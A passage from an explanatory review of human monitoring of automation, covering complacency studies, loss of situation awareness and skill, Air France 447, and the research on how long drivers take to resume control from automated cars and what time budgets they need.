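$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda c}}.$$

If an hour of unnoticed failure at a plant costs 600 times as much as a single check, and failures come every three hours on average, the operator should check every six minutes. If failures come every 300 hours on average, once an hour is enough. An operator who checks every half hour is therefore complacent at the first failure rate and overcautious at the second.

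The answer changes if a failure does all its damage within a short window $w$, as it does on a highway. Let $C$ be the cost of a failure that the driver does not catch in time. With looks spaced further apart than $w$, the chance of catching it is $w/\tau$, and the cost per unit of time is

$$\lambda C + \frac{k-\lambda C w}{\tau}.$$

There is no best interval in the middle. If $\lambda C w$ is greater than $k$, the driver should look at least once in every window, which may be only a couple of seconds long. If it is smaller, the driver might as well never look. An occasional glance is never the best policy, although it probably feels like a sensible compromise. (The model treats looks as instantaneous and failures as unpredictable. A real driver can watch more closely near junctions or in heavy traffic.)

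This also suggests how a driver can abruptly stop watching. After months without a failure, the driver's estimate of $\lambda$ may fall below the threshold at which looking seems worthwhile. But $C$ includes the deaths of other people, like the man in the stationary Honda in Texas, and a driver who leaves those out will set that threshold too high.

Few experiments meet Moray and Inagaki's standard. The 1993 experiment does not, because Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed failures. Merritt and colleagues point out that this definition is somewhat circular, since it includes the supposed effect of complacency.

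*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation and finding the one with the lowest penalty. When the modellers applied this to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so. The modellers concluded that complacency did not fit as an explanation for the poor monitoring. Unlike in the simple formula above, the best way of sampling in their model was the same however reliable the automation was. The standard for good monitoring therefore depends a good deal on the penalties a researcher chooses.

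In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked up. They looked up too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check least. Incomplete checking is better evidence of complacency than a missed failure is, at least if a full check was worth the time it took.

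### Losing track of the situation

A person can watch conscientiously and still be slow to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that makes recommendations from stored rules) and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, because people who watch a system decide don't have to work out what the information means, as they would if they made the decision themselves.

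People may not notice when automation reduces their situation awareness. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator experiment at Macquarie University in which people drove about six kilometres with and without automation. With automation, they rated their situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. This suggests that drivers' own ratings are a poor measure of their awareness.

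### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passive watching is the problem, handing more of a task to the machine should help while the machine works and hurt when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given step or takes on later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

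Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if performance always rises as automation increases and −1 if it always falls.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
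| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off seemed to become much steeper when the machine began to choose actions as well as analyse information. In the six experiments that included both kinds of automation, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. That would matter for cars, because a Level 2 feature chooses and carries out the steering. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments. Rank correlations also measure how consistently performance fell, not how far, so designers cannot use the meta-analysis to estimate how much worse performance would get with one more step of automation.

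Individual experiments disagree about which step matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task with the work divided between person and machine in several ways. They benefited most in normal operation when the machine carried out the actions, but this also hurt their recovery when it failed. Situation awareness was higher when the machine selected the options instead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing actions keeps people in the loop.

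Nearly all the evidence came from people new to the task, most of them students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, and the experimenters found neither the expected drop in workload nor any harm to how the crews handled failures.

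Wickens and colleagues replied that the crews' automation had never failed. It was a computerised system that helped them run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the "failure" was a plant valve that did not close. An aid that keeps working may well help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong advice, which no crew faced.

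They raised several other objections. Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not observe a trade-off between it and performance during failures. With only eight crews per condition, they might have missed a real difference. They measured awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings, however, suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

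The point about what failed seems decisive for overrides, because a person overrides automation when the automation is wrong. But it does not make the meta-analysis a reliable guide to expert work. In a separate response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot deduce from simple tasks how crews will perform in a complex plant. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open in real workplaces. Driving with a Level 2 feature falls somewhere between a laboratory task and plant operation, because the road is far messier than a laboratory task but the supervisor is an ordinary member of the public with no simulator training.

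### Where drivers look on real roads

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) used cameras in private cars, with no experimenter present, to compare where drivers looked just before and after they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 feature. While Autopilot was on, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving, and they did not compensate with longer looks ahead.

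Driving conditions, rather than automation, may explain some of that difference. Drivers choose to switch such a feature on where driving is easy, and often switch it off because they are approaching an exit, roadworks or heavy traffic, when anyone would look at the road more. A fair comparison needs the same stretch of road in similar traffic, which is hard to arrange outside an experiment.

Drivers' habits also change as they use automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to volunteers for a month. By the end of the month, drivers who had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. A one-hour simulator session would not capture this change, so short experiments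 probably overestimate how attentive experienced owners are.

The wider literature is less uniform. Some studies of partial automation found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and others did not. Studies of mental workload also disagreed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) set out to combine the earlier studies because of these conflicts. One likely reason for them is that results depend on whether a study gave its drivers anything else to do. An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that situation awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers took up other tasks.

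None of these glance studies shows complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense, because none specifies how often the drivers should have looked. That standard is fairly easy to set for Level 2, since the driver is supposed to watch throughout. In the earlier braking example, a three-second look at a screen would have used up all the spare time, however reliable the car was on average.

### Losing skill

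Bainbridge expected manual skill to decay with disuse, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots, including those who said they rarely practised, could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising failed instruments.

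Pilots' manual skills seem to hold up better than Bainbridge feared, and their cognitive skills worse. Pilots who did poorly on cognitive tasks also reported more unrelated thoughts while the automation was flying. This could mean that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following the flight in their heads while the computer flies, or just that some pilots are less attentive than others.

More recent evidence comes from Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Within months, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers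 did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may account for part of the drop.

Downes notes that pilots retrain and requalify when they get new automation, while drivers can start using an advanced system without any check on their skills. Drivers who lose some of those skills are likely to find out when they need them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without valid speeds, the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The flight controls also dropped into a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft (flying at such a steep angle to the airflow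 that the wings lose lift).

The aircraft was still flying normally, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. The pilots would have been safe if they had roughly held the existing attitude and thrust. But the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) found in its 2012 final report that the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

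The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling. The crew had to lower the nose to recover, but the stall warning made this harder to see. At very low speeds the computers rejected the readings as invalid and silenced the warning, so when the pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The crew never worked out that they had stalled. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

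The crew were alerted when the automation disconnected, and the pilots took the controls within seconds, but they did not understand what was happening. They could see the altitude falling on their displays but could not reconcile this with the alarms and the unreliable speed readings. They had gone from supervising a quiet flight to explaining a confusing one, with no time in between to build up a picture of the situation. Even so, they had more than four minutes, far longer than a driver gets.

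The BEA's findings only partly support the common description of the crash as a case of pilots losing their flying skills through lack of practice. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the controls respond differently, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height, so they had not acquired these skills in the first place. Automation probably still played a part, because it flew nearly every cruise and left them no routine opportunity to learn. The crash shows how badly such a takeover can go, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, since other Airbus crews had previously lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control.

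### Remedies for poor monitoring

In the 1993 experiment, people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing, which suggests a remedy. Airlines would not make their equipment less reliable every ten minutes to keep pilots alert, but failures can be simulated. Airport security systems do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners then expect to find something, and the airport learns how often each of them misses a weapon. A carmaker could hardly do the same on the road, because a driver who brakes for a simulated obstacle may cause a crash.

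Showing people failures in training is easier. Bahner and colleagues found that participants who had experienced some of the aid's failures beforehand checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, although still not completely. A driver might spend half an hour in a simulator with a car that does not brake for a stationary vehicle. One of the Macquarie researchers, quoted by Downes, says that expecting buyers to train for new features is unrealistic. He and his colleagues favour displays that continuously show what the system is doing and where its limits lie. Carmakers increasingly rely on cameras that monitor the driver's face and issue alerts.

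Designers can also leave more of the task with the person. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded from their meta-analysis that operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern. This makes routine performance worse, which on a highway could mean more of the ordinary lapses that lane-keeping and automatic braking prevent.

A compromise is to hand the whole task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using much the same flight simulation as the 1993 experiment. All participants detected few automation failures during their first 40 minutes. Some then did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they detected significantly more of its failures than people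 whose automation had run throughout. Handing the task back worked about equally well whether the experimenters did it for everyone at a fixed time or only for people who had been monitoring badly.

Ten minutes of manual driving would be a small burden on a driver and might restore some attention and feel for the road. But returning control is riskier in a car than in a computer task, where the switch can be instant and a mistake has no consequences. A car that hands back control every half hour at 70 mph creates a takeover each time, with a driver who may have been looking away from the road.

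## How long people take to resume control

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car hands it back, and found an average of 2.72 seconds. That average is a poor guide to how long a particular driver will take, and the drivers who respond fastest do not always respond well.

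### When to stop the clock

Liang and colleagues end takeover time at the driver's first conscious input, which is usually defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. These thresholds come from a 2013 experiment reported in *Take over!*, in which Gold, Damböck and colleagues reasoned that smaller steering movements only keep the car stable and that lighter braking hardly slows it.

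Other researchers stop timing earlier. An international standard, ISO 21959:2020, ends the interval at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers take to mean the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as hands on the wheel. In the experiment behind *DeepTake* (2020), a system for predicting how drivers will take over, timing stopped when the driver pressed two buttons on the steering wheel at the same time, which a driver could do without having looked at the road.

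Measured times depend heavily on which action counts as resuming control. Gold and Bengler (2014) gave drivers either five or seven seconds of warning. The drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds respectively, and touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. In the 2013 experiment, which used the same two warning times, the first deliberate input came after 2.10 and 2.89 seconds. Measuring to the first touch of the wheel instead of the first deliberate input therefore gives times 0.6 to 1.1 seconds shorter, a difference of 20 to 36 metres of road at 120 km/h. It also makes two more seconds of warning appear to slow drivers by only 0.3 seconds, although their first deliberate input came 0.8 seconds later.

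Liang and colleagues prefer the later endpoint partly because the time people take to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Most of the variation comes afterwards, while the driver works out what to do. But the later endpoint suits emergencies better than non-urgent handovers. On a clear, straight road, a driver may be fully in control and have no reason to brake or steer for several seconds.

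### A simulator experiment with five or seven seconds' warning

The 2013 experiment is typical of the simulator research that followed. Thirty-two BMW employees, averaging 27.6 years old, sat in a complete car on a moving platform, with a three-lane motorway projected around them. They first practised driving by hand, switching the automation on and off, and recognising the takeover request.

In the test drive, the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h and overtook slower vehicles. The experimenters told participants that the system was flawless and that they did not need to monitor it unless it asked them to take over. They also gave participants a visually demanding task in 30-second bursts, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. They meant these instructions to produce a worst case, in which the driver had completely stopped following the road.

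After about 14 minutes, while the participant was busy with the task, a car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed crashed vehicles in the participant's own lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. The crash was five seconds away (about 167 metres at full speed) for half of the participants and seven seconds away (about 233 metres) for the rest. They could stop in their lane or move into the empty middle lane. A comparison group drove the same route by hand and came upon the same crash without a warning tone.

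Gold and colleagues excluded four participants who had noticed the crash scene independently of the request to take over, leaving 28. With five seconds' warning, drivers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds' warning, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. Counting whichever input came first, drivers with the longer warning took about 0.8 seconds longer to act and had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

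People who had been driving by hand reacted after 1.23 seconds on average in the five-second condition, about 0.9 seconds sooner than those in the automated car. But that average comes from only four drivers, excluding one who had changed lanes before the crash came into view. An important strength of the design is that each participant faced the emergency only once, so they could not get faster with practice.

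### Handovers without urgency

Most research has used emergencies, although drivers will probably take over far more often for routine reasons, such as leaving a motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long people take to resume control when there is no emergency. Twenty-six drivers used an automated car in a simulator, once while monitoring it and once while reading a newspaper, and took back control whenever the car asked them to.

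A simulated car travelling at 70 mph prompted drivers to resume control at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to Claims Journal. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, the longest of which is enough time to travel about 800 metres at that speed. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower on average, and their times varied more. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that time pressure changes the median time by 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on how engaged drivers are in another task.

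The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to resume control but may have needed less, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. Zhang and colleagues draw on Heikki Summala's distinction between how quickly drivers can act and how quickly they have reason to act, which comes from his work on braking in ordinary driving. But the slowest driver and the others in the same study knew that another request to take over was never more than 45 seconds away, so people who have not heard one for an hour might well be slower.

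Eriksson and Stanton worried that carmakers would design routine handovers around data from emergencies. A driver who gets seven seconds to take over before an ordinary exit may feel rushed and brake harshly or swerve. Those reactions are acceptable when they avoid a crash, but on an open motorway they endanger other people. Stanton says in the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that the challenge for designers is to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

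### Pooled times from simulators and real cars

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from experiments with 4,556 participants in total. Each mean is for a group of people in one experimental condition, and for ten of the studies it was estimated from the median. The means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, is close to a pure reaction time because people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. The longest comes from an experiment in which the takeover request started a 60-second countdown, so people could reasonably finish what they were doing.

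Takeover times recorded in real cars are lower. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Favarò and others on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. Given that range, a simple average of the four means would be about 1.4 seconds or more, so the overall figure must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers and mostly reflects those that recorded many fast ones.

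The gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds is most likely due to what the drivers were doing beforehand. Manufacturers' cases probably come largely from test cars, whose operators are supposed to watch the road and expect the automation to fail. In the simulator experiments, most participants had another task when they were asked to take over.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulators may also slow people down, because drivers who feel in no danger have less reason to hurry. But they found no significant difference between simple desktop simulators and the most realistic ones, which suggests the effect is fairly small. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, too few to settle the question. The manufacturers may also have stopped timing at different points, which could explain part of the difference between their averages. Neither set of figures gives a direct estimate of how long an ordinary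 owner would take after watching a film for half an hour.

### Why the average misleads

A few very slow takeovers matter more for safety than many average ones. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most fairly close together and a long tail of slow ones. The average therefore doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to run out of time.

An illustration shows how large this group could be. Assume that individual takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time has the familiar bell shape, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. The parameters of the underlying bell curve are then

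$$\sigma=\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{1.45^2}{2.72^2}\right)}\approx 0.50,\qquad \mu=\ln(2.72)-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\approx 0.88,$$

and the share of drivers who take longer than $t$ seconds is $1-\Phi\big((\ln t-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Time since the request | Share of drivers who have not yet acted (assumed distribution) |
|---|---|
| 2.4 seconds | 50% |
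| 4 seconds | 15% |
| 5 seconds | 7% |
| 7 seconds | 1.6% |

If takeover times followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, about 0.16% of drivers would take longer than seven seconds. The skew makes takeovers this slow about ten times as common.

These percentages are calculated rather than measured. Both inputs come from Zhang and colleagues' pooled data, where 1.45 seconds is the spread between group averages, not between individual drivers. That value is still plausible for individuals, since the standard deviations within the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate range from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the lognormal curve to group averages, so applying it to individuals is a further assumption.

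The share of very slow responses also grows quickly as conditions get worse, because groups with slower averages tend to vary more (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82). In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' table, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Under the same lognormal assumption, about 8% of them would take longer than seven seconds, five times the share in the table above.

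Even this probably understates the problem. Some participants never respond, and researchers usually leave them out of the average because they have no takeover time to record. A smooth curve fitted to the recorded times will not predict how often a driver is asleep. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that collisions are outliers in the distribution and that individuals may take much longer than the group averages.

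### What makes takeovers slower or faster

Some of the best evidence on what makes people faster or slower to resume control comes from experiments that compared two conditions and kept everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences between the two conditions across such experiments.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds | 6 or more |
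| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic | +0.49 seconds | 4 or 5 |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds | 6 or more |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds | 4 or 5 |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds | 6 or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds | 6 or more |
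| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 seconds | 4 or 5 |

They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. For a Level 3 car with an audible request, a driver doing a hands-free visual task and a high risk of collision, the model gives 2.15 seconds. Changing three of the conditions gives

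$$\text{mean takeover time} \approx 2.15 \times 1.26^{h} \times 1.20^{r} \times 1.59^{u},$$

where $h$ is 1 if the driver is holding a device, $r$ is 1 if the driver has to take other road users into account, and $u$ is 1 if the situation is not urgent. Each is otherwise 0. A driver holding a phone in traffic would take about 3.3 seconds in an emergency and 5.2 without urgency. The model assumes that the factors multiply in this way. It does not test whether, say, a phone causes more delay in heavy traffic than on an empty road.

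Drivers doing another task take longer to resume control if they are holding something than if they are just looking at something, probably because they have to put the device down and move their arms back to the wheel, which can take longer than understanding the request to take over. But Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between a handheld tablet and a screen in the centre console. Their experiment had 28 participants spread over two time budgets, so it could easily have been too small to detect a difference.

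Experiments also disagree about mental and visual distraction. In the pooled data, tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no significant effect, while visual tasks slowed people a little. But when Yoon and others (2019) tested seven forms of takeover request, drivers holding a phone conversation responded to each one more slowly than drivers watching a video, by 0.09 to 0.31 seconds. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which were about a second.

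Körber and others (2016) varied the number of surrounding vehicles in an urgent scenario. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Most of the increase came between light and medium traffic, possibly because checking one neighbouring car before changing lanes takes much the same work as checking several. Shen and Neyens did not find that traffic slowed drivers, so the effect may depend on whether the other cars are in the way.

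Drivers act sooner when a collision is close, which can make comparisons between studies misleading. In the pooled data, drivers took over slightly faster when they had to make a complex decision than when they only had to keep the car in its lane. The urgency of the situation probably explains this rather than the complexity, because researchers tend to use complex decisions in emergencies.

A driver looking at a phone can easily miss an icon, so alerts that use sound or vibration have an obvious advantage. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the average of 1.41 seconds comes from very few studies. In the experiment by Yoon and others, drivers on the phone responded to a sound only 0.24 seconds sooner than to a visual request. Alerts that show where the hazard is did not shorten takeover time overall, although they might help drivers choose the right response.

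Drivers take over about a second faster the second time than the first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. The pooled average takeover time is therefore probably too low for an owner whose car prompts them to take over for the first time in months.

**Age.** Li and others (2018) found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones. Körber and others found no significant difference between age groups, and Zhang and others found no consistent effect across six experiments, even though some compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

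**Drowsiness.** Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can also come from long, monotonous monitoring. Both make it harder for a driver to regain awareness of the situation. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their model because too few studies record it. Their figure of 1.19 seconds for closed eyes is a poor substitute, because someone resting with closed eyes can still hear the alert and know what it means. A driver who is deeply asleep may take far longer.

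### Fast takeovers and good ones

Because people act quickly when a crash is close, a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. In the 2013 experiment, drivers with five seconds' warning acted sooner than those with seven, but Gold and colleagues judged their responses generally worse. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

Gold and colleagues measured how violently drivers manoeuvred by recording the highest acceleration after the request, combining braking and sideways movement. With five seconds' warning it averaged 6.81 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road, compared with 2.89 for people who had been driving by hand. With seven seconds' warning, the averages were 5.67 and 1.78. (The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant.)

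Lack of time does not fully explain these harsh inputs. Drivers given seven seconds' warning had about 4.1 seconds left when they first acted. Manual drivers for whom the crash appeared five seconds ahead had about 3.8 seconds left when they first acted, but they needed only half as much acceleration. The manual drivers already knew what was around them. Most of the drivers returning from automation changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, and they avoided a collision only because the experimenters had left the middle lane empty.

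Drivers may also misjudge how well they took over. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019), 40 people took control of a simulated car before an S-shaped bend. The drivers left their lane unintentionally in 69% of cases, but all but one described the takeover as successful. Half did not notice the takeover icon, although they also received an audible warning. When they took over, 78% began by steering and accelerating, and about a third of that group later remembered braking instead.

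The car's maximum distance from the centre of the lane averaged 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph. Drivers older than 55 strayed least, which is further evidence against assuming that older people take over badly. Favaro and colleagues call their results preliminary because the sample was small, and a simulated bend may feel different from a real one. But measuring only the time to the first steering input would have missed nearly all of these differences.

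A period of automation can affect driving well after the driver's first input. In another simulator experiment, 16 drivers took over with either 5 or 50 seconds' notice, and researchers followed them through the next minute of manual driving. They controlled their speed and distance better after the longer notice, and also when they had not been playing a game on a tablet. But drivers who had not been playing steered worse during the first ten seconds. Neither the length of the notice nor the game changed the basic pattern of their eye movements. Drivers can therefore recover well in one respect and badly in another, which researchers will not see if they end the experiment when the car clears the obstacle.

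Researchers have no agreed way to combine these aspects into a single score. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature. One common choice is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if both kept their current speeds, and the minimum is the lowest value it reaches during the takeover. Gold and colleagues treated a higher minimum as a sign of a good takeover. Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. Abrupt braking can also endanger the car behind, so a response that scores well in an experiment with no following traffic may cause a crash on a real road.

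Studies on real roads capture behaviour in real traffic, but the conditions are uncontrolled. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems, excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. Because drivers often take over without a request from the system, they timed responses from when the system switched off. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

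In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a car keeps closing until its driver has braked enough to match the speed of the one in front. The recordings came from people using openpilot, driver-assistance software that can control a car or just record its factory system. These people may know more about automation than most car owners. Wang and Zhou conclude that the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead still needs monitoring after the driver takes over, while the braking builds up.

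## Time budgets and late alerts

A driver who has started to brake or steer still needs time to finish the manoeuvre. The time budget therefore has to include a takeover buffer as well as the takeover time:

$$\text{time budget}=\text{takeover time}+\text{takeover buffer}.$$

The notice a car can give its driver depends on its speed and how far ahead its sensors can recognise an obstacle. If they recognise a stationary obstacle only at a distance $R$, a car travelling at speed $v$ can give at most $R/v$ seconds' notice. At 74.7 mph (33.4 metres per second), the speed of the Ford in Texas, the sensors must recognise a stationary vehicle about 234 metres away to give seven seconds' notice, and 334 metres away to give ten. A range of 150 metres allows at most 4.5 seconds at that speed.

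Researchers usually calculate the time budget as if the car kept its speed and lane, but the car can give the driver more time by slowing down while it waits. If the car in the seven-second example braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it would take ten seconds to cover the same 234 metres and would be down to 30 mph by the end. Slowing in fast traffic is risky, though, because another vehicle may be close behind.

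The table below shows roughly what different time budgets would achieve at 74.7 mph. Stopping in time requires a buffer of 2.4 seconds with the hard braking assumed earlier, or 5.6 seconds with gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared. The shares assume the same lognormal spread of takeover times as before.

| Time budget | Distance | Drivers too late to stop by braking hard | Drivers too late to stop by braking gently |
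|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 167 m | 43% | 100% |
| 7 seconds | 234 m | 10% | 85% |
| 10 seconds | 334 m | 1% | 11% |
| 15 seconds | 501 m | less than 0.1% | 0.3% |

The table's figures are calculations, not crash rates. The five-second row is too pessimistic because drivers act sooner when time is short. Many drivers would also steer around the obstacle instead of stopping. But the table shows why a time budget long enough to avoid most crashes can still force most drivers to brake hard.

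### The budgets that researchers recommend

In the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate in their review, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. That range depends partly on which budgets the experimenters chose to test. In eight of the eleven, they recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one, so those experiments can't show whether even more time would have been better.

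The recommendations also depend on what counts as a good takeover. Wan and Wu tested six budgets between 3 and 60 seconds for one that was safe without being inefficient, and judged ten seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan asked older people how they felt about their takeovers and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable budget varies with speed too, as Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

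Experiments with distracted drivers usually give them seven seconds to take control, although Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds.

To estimate how much of the budget should be buffer, the same review subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget in ten of the experiments. The mean buffer was 6.00 seconds, more than twice the mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One experiment, which recommended 15 seconds, raises the mean considerably, and the median is about 5.4 seconds. Both values are close to the 5.6 seconds that a driver needs to stop gently from 74.7 mph. However, researchers recommended these budgets for other reasons, and any arbitrary choices they made also affect the buffer estimate.

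### Whether a budget can be too long

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, peak, and then slowly get worse. Drivers who receive a request long before they can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm and not respond. Long budgets also make takeovers inefficient.

The evidence for the rising half of this curve is much better than the evidence for the falling half. Several experiments found that very short time budgets lead to worse takeovers, and that extra time eventually stops making them safer. The warning about false alarms comes from Huang and Pitts, who tested budgets of only four and seven seconds, so they did not test very early requests. More direct support for the falling half comes from an experiment in which drivers preferred an interval of seven seconds and paid more attention to their other task when given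 nine. The curve is a qualitative sketch, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to quantify it.

A car could avoid the problem by splitting the request in two. An early signal would tell the driver to get ready, without requiring any action, and a later one would tell them to take over. The driver would then have less reason to read the early signal as a mistake.

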